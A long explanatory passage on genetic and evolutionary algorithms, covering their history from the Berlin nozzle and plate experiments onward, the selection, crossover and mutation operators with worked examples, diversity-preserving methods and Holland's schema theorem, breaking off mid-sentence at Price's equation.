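# Genetic Algorithms: How Evolutionary Search Finds Solutions Nobody Designed, and the Risks That Are Hard to Foresee

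## What a genetic algorithm is

A genetic algorithm is a computer method for searching through possible solutions to a problem. It keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering those that scored well. After many rounds, the collection usually holds better candidates than it did at the start. The method is broadly modeled on biological evolution and belongs to a wider family, the evolutionary algorithms, which all work by variation and selection. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) writes that such programs are used both to solve problems and to model systems that evolve.

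### A task that is easy to score

The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one. In an early case from the late 1960s, the German engineer Hans-Paul Schwefel and his colleague Klockgether wanted to find the internal shape of a jet nozzle that would get the most thrust from a mixture of water and steam. Nobody could calculate that flow. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a history of the early work, lists the obstacles, including slow droplets dragging on fast steam and supersonic speeds behind the throat, and adds that the calculation was still not possible when the book was published. But the engineers could measure the thrust of any particular nozzle by building it and running it.

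TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes how experimenters built nozzles from conical segments, with a joint every 10 mm. The inlet had to be 32 mm wide and the narrowest point 6 mm, but the number of segments before and after the narrowest point could vary, as could the width at the other joints. The experimenters began with one nozzle, changed the design at random, built the new version and measured its thrust. Some changes duplicated or removed a segment. They kept the new nozzle if it gave more thrust and otherwise went back to the old one. After about 200 rounds and 45 improvements, they had a very good nozzle with a shape that TU Dortmund calls "strange".

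Schwefel and Klockgether had supplied a test and a way of writing a nozzle down as numbers. Nobody drew the final shape. Holland, in *Genetic Algorithms*, saw the same attraction for software: the American computer scientist who introduced the genetic algorithm counted specification among the greatest hurdles in writing a program, and natural selection gets rid of it. (Strictly, the nozzle came out of an evolution strategy, a sibling of the genetic algorithm that in its simplest form has one parent and one child.)

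### The vocabulary and the loop

The *genome* is the encoded form of a candidate, and variation acts on it. For the nozzle, it was two counts of segments followed by a list of diameters. The *phenotype* is what the genome produces when someone decodes or runs it, which here is the nozzle itself. The test measures the phenotype. Genetic algorithms in the strict sense write the genome as a string of bits, so they need a decoding step. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe the usual one, which cuts the string into pieces, reads each piece as a whole number and scales that number to the permitted range. Suppose a diameter can range from 6 to 32 mm and is encoded in eight bits. The string 10110010 is 178 in binary, and the maximum is 255, so the diameter is 178/255 of the way from 6 to 32, or about 24.1 mm.

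A *population* is the set of candidates at one time, and a *generation* is one round of scoring and breeding. The *fitness function* is the rule that gives each candidate the score used for selection. The *evaluator* is whatever runs the candidate and computes that score. Schwefel used a test rig, but the evaluator is more often a program or a simulator. The fitness function and the evaluator can fail separately. For example, maximum thrust may be the wrong goal, or the thrust gauge may stick even though the goal is right.

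Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, give a general scheme that all the branches of the family share. In plain words:

```
fill the population with random genomes
score every genome with the evaluator
repeat until the score is good enough or time runs out:
    choose parents, favouring high scores
    make children by crossover and mutation
    score the children
    let children replace some or all of the old population
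```

Crossover combines parts of two parents' genomes into a new one, and mutation changes a genome at random. The choice of parents is also partly random, since most versions give even weak candidates some chance of breeding. *Selection pressure* is how strongly that choice favours candidates with better scores.

A genetic algorithm works by trial and error, and it beats blind guessing only when children resemble their parents in performance as well as in form. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, call this the heredity principle, meaning that similar individuals have similar fitness. Where the principle fails, a parent's score doesn't predict its children's scores, so selecting high-scoring parents doesn't help the algorithm find better solutions.

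Nothing in the seven lines is specific to nozzles. Eiben and Smith point out that only the decoding and the fitness function depend on the problem, so the rest of the code can evolve timetables as well as nozzles. But very often, Eiben and Schoenauer write, the fitness function is the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. If the designer also wanted a light nozzle but left weight out of the score, nothing in the loop favours a light one.

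### Three conditions, and two kinds of selection

Evolution can happen without DNA or a computer. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution occurs wherever there is copying, variation among the copies, and a difference in how well the variants do. All three are necessary. Without copying, a good solution leaves no descendants. Without variation, copies of the best member of the first batch fill the population and the search ends. If all variants do equally well, genomes still change but drift in no particular direction. In a program, copying and variation can be as simple as duplicating a piece of data in memory and changing some of its elements.

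Differences in success can come from a criterion that people choose. A horse breeder decides which animals mate, and a programmer can select candidates in a similar way with a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose programmer scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, then breeds from those that went farthest. In this *breeder setting*, people set the fitness function and control which candidates reproduce. In the *ecosystem setting*, nobody states a goal. Programs compete for processor time or for memory to copy themselves into, and those that last long enough to reproduce become more common. Researchers have built such systems mostly to study evolution itself.

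Genetic algorithms work like selective breeding, but they give people far more control over what can evolve. Eiben and Smith observe that for millennia humans could interfere only with survival and mating, whereas a programmer also designs the genome and the ways it can change. But programmers have less chance to change the goal along the way. A breeder who finds that her fastest colt bites can immediately change what she selects for. A programmer usually fixes the fitness function before the run begins, and the algorithm may then work through thousands of candidates that no person ever looks at.

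### Where the method came from

The idea is about as old as the programmable computer. Alan Turing wrote about genetic or evolutionary search in 1948, according to the survey *Intelligent Computing* (2022). In the 1950s a few researchers, including Nils Aall Barricelli in Princeton and the Australian geneticist Alex Fraser, simulated evolution on early machines, mainly to study biology. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) dates the general use of evolution to solve problems to the early 1960s, and by 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann had run computer tests on what he called "optimization by evolution and recombination". Hardly anyone outside the field noticed this work for almost three decades, which Bäck and colleagues attribute mainly to weak computers but also to faults in the early methods.

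The first experiments in Berlin used no computer. On 12 June 1964 Schwefel and Ingo Rechenberg, then students at the Technical University, put six flat strips joined by five adjustable hinges into a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag. Each hinge had 51 positions, which made 51⁵, or 345,025,251, possible shapes. They chose the problem because they already knew that the best shape was flat. To mutate the shape, they threw chips with a plus on one side and a minus on the other. In the simplest version, they used two chips for a hinge. Two pluses moved it one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and one of each left it in place.

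Some critics had predicted that such a search would take years, or millions of years. Rechenberg (2000) reports that the plate was practically flat after 300 generations in the first run and after about 200 in other runs. It never became perfectly flat, because selection could not improve the shape further once the differences in drag were too small to measure.

Lawrence Fogel and his co-workers in the United States developed evolutionary programming in the same decade, aiming to create artificial intelligence. They evolved finite-state machines, abstract devices that read a symbol, move to a new internal state and output a symbol in response. A machine scored well if its output correctly predicted the next symbol in the sequence. Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* followed in 1975. He had proposed the genetic algorithm as a general model of adaptive processes,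 and it became heavily used for optimisation only later. In the early 1990s John Koza promoted genetic programming, in which the genomes are themselves computer programs. In *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*, Koza describes the ambition as getting a computer to solve a problem "without explicitly programming it".

Eiben and Schoenauer, and more briefly Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, distinguish the branches by what they vary and how. In their classic forms:

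| Branch | Genome | Source of new genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (Holland) | String of bits | Crossover of two parents, with rare flips of single bits |
| Evolution strategy (Rechenberg, Schwefel) | List of numbers | Random changes to all the numbers at once, small changes more often than large ones |
| Evolutionary programming (Fogel) | Finite-state machine | Changing an output, a transition or the starting state; adding or deleting a state |
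| Genetic programming (Koza) | Program in the form of a tree | Crossover and mutation of branches of the tree |

The groups worked in isolation until they began to meet in the early 1990s, and they disagreed about crossover. Holland's followers thought it essential and treated mutation as necessary but secondary. The Berlin experiments did not use crossover because the institute lacked the several wind tunnels and test objects needed to run trials side by side. Eiben and Schoenauer write that researchers in the other two early branches later called crossover potentially harmful. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* disputes the common view that evolution strategies researchers opposed it, since Rechenberg had shown its advantage in his 1971 dissertation. Most of the field now accepts that the value of crossover depends on the problem.

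Who came first is also debatable. *A History of Metaheuristics* dates the true start of the field to Holland's book because, it argues, he was the first to recognise the importance of both a population and crossover. That seems too generous to Holland, since Bremermann was testing recombination on a computer more than a decade earlier. The branch names have since lost much of their precision, and people often use "genetic algorithm" for methods whose genomes contain no bit strings.

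### The comparison with gradient descent

Neural networks, the basis of most current AI systems, come out of a different search. A network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and gradient descent improves them step by step. If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the error they produce, each step computes the slope of the error, ∇L(θ), and moves a small distance η downhill:

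θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

This requires a slope, so the error must be differentiable, which roughly means that it changes smoothly as the parameters change, without jumps or corners. The nozzle did not meet this condition, because nobody had a formula for its thrust and its number of segments had to be a whole number. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the score. Eiben and Smith list non-differentiable and noisy scores among the conditions in which it competes well, especially if there is plenty of computing time.

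Rechenberg and Schwefel had tried adjusting their hinged plate one hinge at a time, and had also tried a stepwise version of following the slope. Both methods left the plate stuck in an S-shaped fold, and random changes to all the hinges together got it out. This was a single small experiment with a coarse gauge, however, and Schwefel soon found that his own method could fail too. For his diploma thesis of 1965, he ran it on a Zuse Z23 computer, using 1,000 random numbers copied from a book, to climb a simple mathematical ridge. The search could get stuck at points that were not even local optima, because the permitted steps could not reach a better point close by. He saw no need to test a gradient method on the ridge, because the problem would have been too easy for it. Where a slope is available, following it usually takes much less computation, because one calculation gives a direction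 for every parameter at once, while testing a mutated candidate yields a single number.

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and argues for a pause in AI development, thinks the likeness between natural selection and gradient descent matters more than the difference. In *AI is found, not designed*, she describes them as basically the same process, since both reach better solutions through local steps. This is too strong as a general statement. She refers to conditions under which the two are equivalent, which implies that elsewhere they are not, and crossover between two distant parents can produce a jump that following a slope would not. Her main point, that engineers who train a network build the search but do not write what it finds, still holds.

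Both methods therefore find a solution by its results, without explaining why it works. Engineers traditionally build a simplified formal model of the problem first and then solve the model, as Bäck and colleagues describe. The model gives a reason for the answer, although the answer may not fit the real problem. Schwefel and Klockgether had no such reason for their nozzle, only a thrust reading and a series of 45 improvements. Critics complained that the shape was not optimal, but nobody knew the optimum, so nobody could prove or disprove the complaint.

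## Selection, recombination and mutation, step by step

The designer of a genetic algorithm has to decide how to represent a candidate solution, how to choose parents, how to combine them and how much to change their children. In his 1989 textbook, David Goldberg, a former student of Holland's, made the simplest choice each time in an example small enough to work by hand. The numbers are in *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a transcription by TJHSST, a high school in Virginia.

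### One generation by hand

The task is to find the whole number x between 0 and 31 that makes x² as large as possible. The answer is obviously 31, so the algorithm's progress is easy to judge. The genome is x written as five bits, the fitness is x², and coin tosses determine the first four strings.

| String | x | Fitness x² | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
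| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

The first step is selection, which TJHSST's *A Simple Genetic Algorithm* describes as spinning a biased roulette wheel. Each string has a slot whose width is its share of the total fitness of 1,170. Four spins fill a *mating pool* of four strings, so each string's expected number of copies is four times its share. In Goldberg's draw, 24 came up twice and 8 not at all.

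The algorithm then pairs the strings in the pool at random, picks a random cutting point for each pair, and swaps everything after the cut.

| Parents | Children | x | Fitness x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110\|1 and 1100\|0 | 01100 and 11001 | 12 and 25 | 144 and 625 |
| 11\|000 and 10\|011 | 11011 and 10000 | 27 and 16 | 729 and 256 |

Mutation comes last. TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* gives each bit a 0.001 chance of flipping. Its four strings have only 20 bits in total, so the expected number of flips is 0.02, and the example therefore shows no mutations.

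Mean fitness has risen from about 293 to about 439, and the best score from 576 to 729. Most of the rise in the mean came from selection, since the mating pool (13, 24, 24 and 19) already had a mean fitness of 420.5 before crossover. Crossover only moves bits between strings, so it cannot change the sum of the x values. For example, 13 + 24 and 12 + 25 both make 37. It raised mean fitness by spreading the values further apart, which increased the sum of their squares. Selection only makes copies, so 27, which was not in the first population, had to come from crossover. That also depended on luck, because if the second cut had fallen after the first bit, both children would have been copies of their parents.

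Although the mean is rising, the new population may lose a bit it needs. Reaching 31 requires a 1 in every position, and the only string with a 1 in the middle is 12, which is now the worst of the four. The probability that the next four spins all miss it is (1 − 144/1754)⁴, or about 71 per cent. If they do, every string will have a 0 in the middle, and crossover alone cannot get beyond 11011, which is 27. Only mutation can then restore the 1, and with four strings and a rate of 0.001 it flips a middle bit about once in 250 generations.

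### Encoding

Ordinary binary happens to suit x². Suppose instead that the best value were 16 and the population had reached 15. In binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so mutation would have to flip all five bits at once. With a 1/5 chance per bit, that happens on average once in 3,125 attempts. Flipping a single bit turns 15 into 31, 7, 11, 13 or 14. This encoding breaks the heredity principle because similar strings can have very different values, as with 15 and 31, and similar values can have very different strings, as with 15 and 16.

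*Gray code* assigns the same strings to the same numbers in a different order, so that neighbouring numbers always differ in one bit. In the usual version, 15 is 01000 and 16 is 11000. Mutating 15 into 16 now requires flipping the first bit and no others, which has a probability of 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 8 per cent. The new encoding makes this step much more likely without changing the problem or the score. However, a single flip can still cause a large jump, such as from 0 (00000) to 31 (10000).

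If the solution consists of measurements, such as the diameters of a nozzle, designers often use a list of real numbers instead of bits, as in an evolution strategy. For problems about order, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, the genome is a *permutation*, a list in which every city appears exactly once. Mutation can swap two cities or reverse a stretch of the tour. In genetic programming, the genome is a tree. The expression (x + 3) × y, for example, has the multiplication at the root, the sum on one branch and y on the other. Mutation replaces a branch with a newly generated one.

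An encoding can be too narrow or too broad. Schwefel and Klockgether's nozzle was a series of conical segments, so their search could not have found a smoothly curved wall, even if a curve gave more thrust. A very broad encoding can express almost any candidate, including an enormous number that do not work. If nearly all of the first population scores zero, selection has almost no basis for choosing parents.

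### Selection

The roulette wheel implements *proportional selection*. In a population of N candidates with fitness values f_1 to f_N, the probability that a given spin selects candidate i is:

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N)

A serious drawback of the rule is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 10,000 to every score in Goldberg's example leaves the order of the strings unchanged, but the probability for 24 falls from 49 to 25.7 per cent and the probability for 8 rises from 5.5 to 24.4 per cent, so selection almost stops. Something similar happens late in many runs, when all the candidates are good and their scores are close together. Early in a run, one candidate can dominate instead. If it scores 97 and three others score 1 each, it takes 97 per cent of the wheel, although it may be good only by comparison with three very bad ones.

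*Rank selection* avoids this by ignoring the size of the differences. It sorts the population and gives the worst candidate rank 0 and the best rank N − 1. In the linear version, a candidate of rank r has the probability:

p = (2 − β)/N + 2r(β − 1)/(N(N − 1))

The designer sets β, the expected number of copies of the best candidate, between 1 and 2. A value close to 1 gives almost no selection pressure, and 2 gives the most that this version allows.

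In *tournament selection* the algorithm draws k candidates at random and puts the best of them in the mating pool, then repeats this until the pool is full. It never needs the total fitness or a sorted list, which makes it easy to spread over many processors. *Truncation selection* keeps a fixed fraction of the population, perhaps the best 10 or 50 per cent, and gives every survivor the same chance. For Goldberg's four strings, the probabilities per draw are:

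| x | Proportional | Rank (β = 2) | Tournament of two different strings | Truncation (best half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49.2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 | 30.9% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 13 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for rank and tournament are the same because linear ranking and tournaments of two have the same expected result in general, as Goldberg and Deb proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

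They also gave the field a way to measure selection pressure, the *takeover time*. This is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill the population with copies of the best candidate, with no crossover or mutation. For tournaments the derivation is short. Let Q be the fraction of the population that is not a copy of the best. A tournament can produce such a candidate only if all k contestants come from that fraction, so Q becomes Q^k after one generation, and after t generations the starting value has the exponent k^t. It starts at 1 − 1/N. Takeover is practically complete when Q has fallen to 1/N, and solving for t gives approximately:

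t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k

For N = 100 and k = 2, this is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about 8.8. Even under the mildest tournament, then, one candidate in a hundred can displace all the others in about nine generations. With k = 8 it takes about three. Goldberg and Deb also analysed proportional selection, and their formula gives about 230 generations for an evenly spread population of 100 whose scores follow x². They caution that these figures don't measure how long a real run needs to find the optimum, because a real run also has to assemble the best candidate from pieces.

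When selection pressure is too high, relatives of an early leader fill the population before the algorithm has searched elsewhere. Low pressure slows improvement and also lets variety disappear by chance, which biologists call *genetic drift*. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, ran selection alone on a test that gives every string the same score, 100. Under the roulette wheel, 100 random strings of 100 bits became identical after 205 generations on average. Populations of 200 took 394 generations and populations of 400 took 818, so the time grew roughly in proportion to size. The wheel is spun once for each place in the new population, and in each generation about 37 per cent of the strings are never picked. Without mutation, a lost string never returns.

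Much of the drift comes from the roulette wheel. Stochastic universal sampling, a variant, spins the wheel once with N evenly spaced pointers, so when all strings score equally, each gets exactly one copy. Gulayeva and colleagues stopped their runs with this method after 100,000 generations, when the populations were still varied. The sampling method is therefore an easy thing to check when a population loses variety under weak selection, although the test left out crossover and mutation, which every practical algorithm has in some form.

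### Crossover

Goldberg's example uses *one-point crossover*, which makes a single cut. *Two-point crossover* makes two cuts and swaps the stretch between them, and *uniform crossover* tosses a coin at each position to decide whether to swap. The methods differ in which children they can produce. The parents 11000 and 10011 disagree in three positions, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to mix them, counting the parents themselves. One-point crossover can produce six of these but not 11010 or 10001, which come from swapping the fourth bit alone. Two-point and uniform crossover can produce both.

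One-point crossover also treats positions unequally. Every cut separates the first bit from the last, but only one cut separates any two neighbours. If two bits are valuable only in combination, they are much more likely to stay together when they are side by side. The choice of crossover and the order of the genome therefore depend on each other, and a designer who doesn't know which parts of a solution work together has to guess. Holland's schema theorem quantifies this risk of separation.

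In some encodings, ordinary crossover produces children that are not valid solutions. Take two tours of five cities, ABCDE and CEABD, and cut both after the second city. The first child is ABABD, which visits A and B twice and misses C and E. The second is CECDE, which visits C and E twice and misses A and B. *Order crossover* avoids this by copying a stretch from one parent and filling the gaps with the missing cities in the other parent's order. With AB from the first tour and the rest in the order of the second, the child is ABCED, a valid tour with something from both parents. Designers can instead repair invalid children or give them a low score, but a population of mostly invalid candidates wastes most of its evaluations.

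When programs are represented as trees, swapping a branch of one for a branch of another always gives a valid tree, provided the parts accept each other's outputs. But a branch that was useful in one program may do nothing in another, so the child may behave very differently from its parents.

Too much crossover breaks up good combinations faster than selection can spread them. In Goldberg and Deb's analysis, a combination's net growth is its growth under selection multiplied by the fraction of copies that survive crossover and mutation. Tournaments of two can at most double the copies of a good combination in each generation, so it declines if crossover and mutation break more than half of them. Genitor, an algorithm that replaces one member of the population at a time, always the worst, selects so strongly that a combination can grow about 7.4-fold in the same period. It could therefore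 tolerate the loss of about 86 per cent of the copies, but Goldberg and Deb expect more premature convergence.

With too little crossover, good features that arise in different candidates are rarely combined, and each line of descent has to find all of them by mutation. Crossover also has less effect as the population becomes uniform, even if its settings stay the same, because crossing two identical parents only produces copies of them.

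### Mutation

For bit strings the usual mutation rate is 1/n, where n is the length of the string, so that on average one bit flips per child. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (2020) gives the general formula. If each bit flips independently with probability χ/n, the probability of turning a parent into one particular child that differs from it in H positions is:

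(χ/n)^H × (1 − χ/n)^(n − H)

At the usual rate (χ = 1), the probability that a copy is unchanged (H = 0) is (1 − 1/n)^n. This is 0.366 for n = 100 and approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as strings get longer. So about 37 per cent of copies are unchanged, about another 37 per cent have exactly one flipped bit, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more. Most children are identical to the parent or very close to it, but any string can in principle turn into any other in a single step.

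If the mutation rate is too low, bits that the population has lost do not come back, as with the missing middle bit in Goldberg's example. If the rate is as high as 1/2, each child is a random string regardless of its parent, and the algorithm is only guessing. Mutation becomes harmful at rates far below 1/2, though, and the exact threshold depends on selection pressure.

With tournaments of two, the best candidate in a large population gets about two copies in the mating pool on average. At the usual mutation rate, only 37 per cent of copies survive unchanged, leaving an average of 0.74. The best candidate therefore dies out unless mutation improves some of the other copies or changes only bits that do not matter. With tournaments of three, the average is 1.1, so the best candidate can spread. In general, k × e^(−χ) must exceed 1, where k is the tournament size and χ is the average number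 of bits mutated per copy. Equivalently, χ must stay below ln k, a limit known as the *error threshold*. *On Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau* (2020) requires a tournament size at least slightly above e^χ, or three at the usual rate, for one of its guarantees of efficient search.

A good mutation rate is often just under the threshold. *Non-Elitist Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) used tournaments of eight and set the rate at 95 per cent of the threshold, or about two flips per child. But the best balance between mutation and selection depends on the problem. In *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lehre and Yao (2010) constructed problems on which a small change in either the mutation rate or the selection strength makes the search exponentially slower. A designer who tunes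 the two separately may therefore miss a combination that works.

When the genome is a list of real numbers, the size of a mutation matters more than how often it happens. Steps that are too small slow the search and keep it on whatever hill it started on. Large steps jump over the optimum once the candidate is close to it. The best size shrinks during a run, so Rechenberg proposed, as a rule of thumb, enlarging the steps when more than one mutation in five is an improvement and reducing them when fewer are. Later evolution strategies put the step sizes into the genome, so they evolve along with the solution.

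### Elitism

The steps so far do not guarantee that the best candidate survives. In Goldberg's example, the best string of the first generation, 24, does not appear in the second, but this does no harm because 27 replaces it. In a population of 100 with tournaments of two, the algorithm draws 200 contestants per generation. If it draws them independently, the chance that the best candidate is never drawn is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even if the best candidate is selected, crossover and mutation can still damage it.

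*Elitism* removes this risk by carrying the best candidate, or the best few, into the next generation unchanged, so the best score can never fall. It also relaxes the error threshold, because the original survives even if its mutated copies are worse. Some algorithms are elitist throughout. They add one or a few children at a time and then delete the worst members of the combined population, so a good candidate survives even if it never breeds.

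Too many elite places leave little room for new candidates, and the survivors' descendants soon crowd out the rest. Elitism is also risky when scores are noisy, because a mediocre candidate with one lucky score keeps its place indefinitely unless the program scores it again. Without elitism, it would lose that advantage at the next evaluation.

Losing the current best candidate could help a non-elitist algorithm leave a local optimum. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) notes that practitioners often use such algorithms, but that theory had so far produced little convincing evidence that non-elitism is useful. Proofs about populations are difficult, so the lack of them is only weak evidence against the practice. For most purposes, keeping one elite candidate preserves the best solution found and has little downside.

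### Premature convergence and its remedies

*Premature convergence* is the loss of variety in a population before the algorithm has found a good solution. A single draw could cause it in Goldberg's population of four strings. Larger populations lose variety in the same way, though less visibly, because the fitness function scores each candidate only as a whole. If the first good candidate has a bad bit that hardly affects its score, selection copies that bit along with the good ones. By the time the bit starts to matter, every candidate may have it. Mutation can restore a single missing bit quite quickly, but if an improvement needs three particular flips at once in a 100-bit string, the chance per child at the usual rate is below one in a million.

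A simple test problem, TwoMax, isolates the effect. A bit string's score is the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger, so there are two equally high peaks, at all ones and all zeros. In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) studied an elitist algorithm that repeatedly adds one child and deletes the worst member. It doesn't favour good parents but chooses them at random. Even so, they proved that for any population of practical size, it is very unlikely to find both peaks in a reasonable time. Candidates on one slope take over the population soon after the start, while both groups are still far from their peaks.

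Corus and colleagues propose reversing the usual rule and breeding from the worst candidate. The next attempt then goes to the slope where progress has fallen behind, which lets it catch up. They don't recommend always choosing the worst, because a worst candidate on a poor local peak would keep breeding until one of its children escaped. They prefer small tournaments in which the loser becomes the parent. This gave better results than choosing parents at random on two standard families of hard problems, one about satisfying logical conditions and the other about packing a knapsack. On the logical problems, however, independent runs with a single candidate did better than any of the populations, so preserving variety within one population isn't always worthwhile.

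Changing the pressure over time is a less drastic option. Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with weak selection and gradually strengthening it, so that the algorithm does not settle minor features before the major ones. Vajda, Eiben and Hordijk, in *Parameter Control Methods for Selection Operators in Genetic Algorithms*, compared several ways of varying the pressure during a run on three groups of test functions and found that varying it often improved performance.

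**Fitness sharing** makes crowded places less attractive. It divides each candidate's score by a count of its near neighbours:

shared fitness of i = f_i / [s(d_i1) + s(d_i2) + … + s(d_iN)]

Here d_ij is the distance between candidates i and j, and s falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at a radius the designer chooses. Ten identical candidates on a peak of height 100 then each get a fitness of 10, while a single candidate on a distant peak of height 40 keeps its 40 and will out-breed each of them. If the radius is too large, the algorithm treats separate peaks as one and may abandon some of them. If it is too small, few candidates count as neighbours and the crowding continues. The method also requires a sensible measure of distance, which is easy to define for bit strings and much harder for programs.

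Other methods restrict which candidates compete with each other. In *restricted tournament selection*, the algorithm picks a small random group from the population and finds the member most similar to the new child. The child replaces that member only if it is at least as good. This is meant to make similar candidates compete mainly with each other, but *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) shows how it fails on TwoMax when the group is too small. All the group's members may come from the opposite slope, so the child competes with a candidate unlike itself. Candidates on one slope can then replace all those on the other just before the latter reach their peak.

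**Separate islands** are smaller populations, split from the original one, that evolve independently and occasionally exchange a few candidates. Their small size makes them more vulnerable to drift. By the measurements of Gulayeva and colleagues, an island of 100 strings loses its variety about four times as fast as a single population of 400. But different islands lose different features, so variety survives across the islands as a group, and a migrant can bring back a feature that its new island has lost. Frequent migration turns the islands back into one large population, and with no migration they are just several small runs. Goldberg and Deb add that exchange helps only if crossover can splice the migrants' good parts into the local candidates, which it cannot do for some encodings.

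**Novelty search** drops the goal from selection altogether. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced it, rewarded candidates for behaving differently from those the algorithm had already seen. The score is the average distance between the candidate's behaviour and its m closest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates:

novelty = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_m) / m

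Their best-known example is a simulated robot in a maze, whose behaviour is defined as the place where it stops. A fitness function that measures closeness to the exit can draw the population into a dead end right beside it, since every way out first leads further away. Under novelty search, stopping in the dead end no longer scores well after a few robots have done it, so selection favours robots that stop elsewhere, and eventually one reaches the exit. The program still has to check for success, but it does not use that check to choose parents. This works well when there are few interesting ways to behave. In a large space of behaviours, the algorithm can go on collecting new but useless ones indefinitely.

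**MAP-Elites**, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, keeps the goal but applies it separately to each type of behaviour. The designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For a six-legged robot, the features might be the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

```
pick an occupied cell at random and copy its candidate
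mutate the copy, with or without crossover
run it, and measure both its score and its features
put it in the matching cell if the cell is empty or it beats the occupant
```

A fast hopping gait therefore never displaces a slower gait that keeps all six feet on the ground for longer, because they occupy different cells. The algorithm keeps the best candidate found for each type, and a mediocre candidate in one cell can be the ancestor of an excellent one in another. Five levels for each of six feet already make 15,625 cells, and if the grid is much finer than the computing budget allows, most occupants are never compared with a strong competitor. With very few cells, the method becomes an ordinary elitist algorithm. Because every cell keeps its best-scoring candidate, noisy measurements can fill the grid with candidates that scored well by luck unless the program retests them.

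## When evolutionary search works and when it fails

In the 1970s, Holland tried to explain why breeding from good candidates can produce better ones. He argued that when selection scores whole strings, it also multiplies the good fragments those strings share. For years, most people in the field treated his inequality about these fragments as the foundation of the theory. It is correct, but it explains much less than they thought.

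### The schema theorem

Such a fragment is called a *schema*, a template made of 0s, 1s and a wildcard `*` that matches either. The schema `1****` matches every five-bit string that begins with 1. The *order* o of a schema is the number of its fixed positions, and its *defining length* d is the distance from the first fixed position to the last. For example, `*11**0*` has order 3 and defining length 4, because its fixed positions are the second, third and sixth.

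Suppose m strings in the population match a schema H and have average fitness f(H). Under proportional selection, the expected number of copies of a string in the mating pool is f_i/mean f, so the expected total for the m strings is m · f(H)/mean f. In Goldberg's example, `1****` matches the strings for 24 and 19, whose average fitness is 468.5. The average for the whole population is 292.5, so the expected number of matching strings in the mating pool is 2 · 468.5/292.5, or about 3.2. The actual draw produced 3.

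Crossover and mutation then destroy some of these copies. With probability p_c a string of length L undergoes one-point crossover, and d of the L − 1 possible cuts fall between the outermost fixed positions. Only those cuts can separate the fixed bits, so crossover destroys at most a fraction p_c·d/(L − 1) of the copies. If each bit flips with probability p_m, all o fixed bits survive with probability (1 − p_m)^o, which is at least 1 − o·p_m. Multiplying the two survival rates and dropping a small positive term gives Holland's inequality:

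expected copies next generation ≥ m · (f(H)/mean f) · [1 − p_c·d/(L − 1) − o·p_m]

The result is only a lower bound because a cut between the fixed bits doesn't destroy the schema if the other parent supplies the same bits, and because crossover and mutation sometimes create the schema in strings that lacked it.

For example, suppose a schema fixes three neighbouring bits in a 21-bit string, so that o = 3 and d = 2. Strings that match it are 20 per cent fitter than average, p_c is 0.7 and p_m is 0.01. Crossover destroys at most 7 per cent of the copies and mutation at most 3 per cent, so the number of copies grows by a factor of at least 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.08 per generation. At that rate it would double in about nine generations, provided the fitness advantage lasted. If the same three bits were spread out so that d = 15, the possible loss to crossover would rise to 52.5 per cent and the minimum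 growth factor would fall to 1.2 × 0.445, or about 0.53. Matching strings would then have to be about 2.25 times as fit as average before the inequality guaranteed growth.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest state the *building-block hypothesis* that a genetic algorithm works well when short, low-order schemas with high fitness can recombine into larger schemas with even higher fitness. The schema theorem does not prove this, because it counts copies of fragments already in the population and has no term for the quality of the new strings that crossover makes from them.

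Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, illustrates the gap with a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one string has a high score and all others have the same low score. If the population already contains the high-scoring string, all of that string's short schemas have above-average fitness, so they multiply as the schema theorem predicts. But crossing that string with another will most likely produce a low-scoring one. The theorem holds even when the encoding assigns strings to solutions at random, in which case no genetic algorithm can be expected to beat blind guessing.

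Altenberg also showed that Holland's result is a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970 for biological populations. For any measurable trait z, it has the form:

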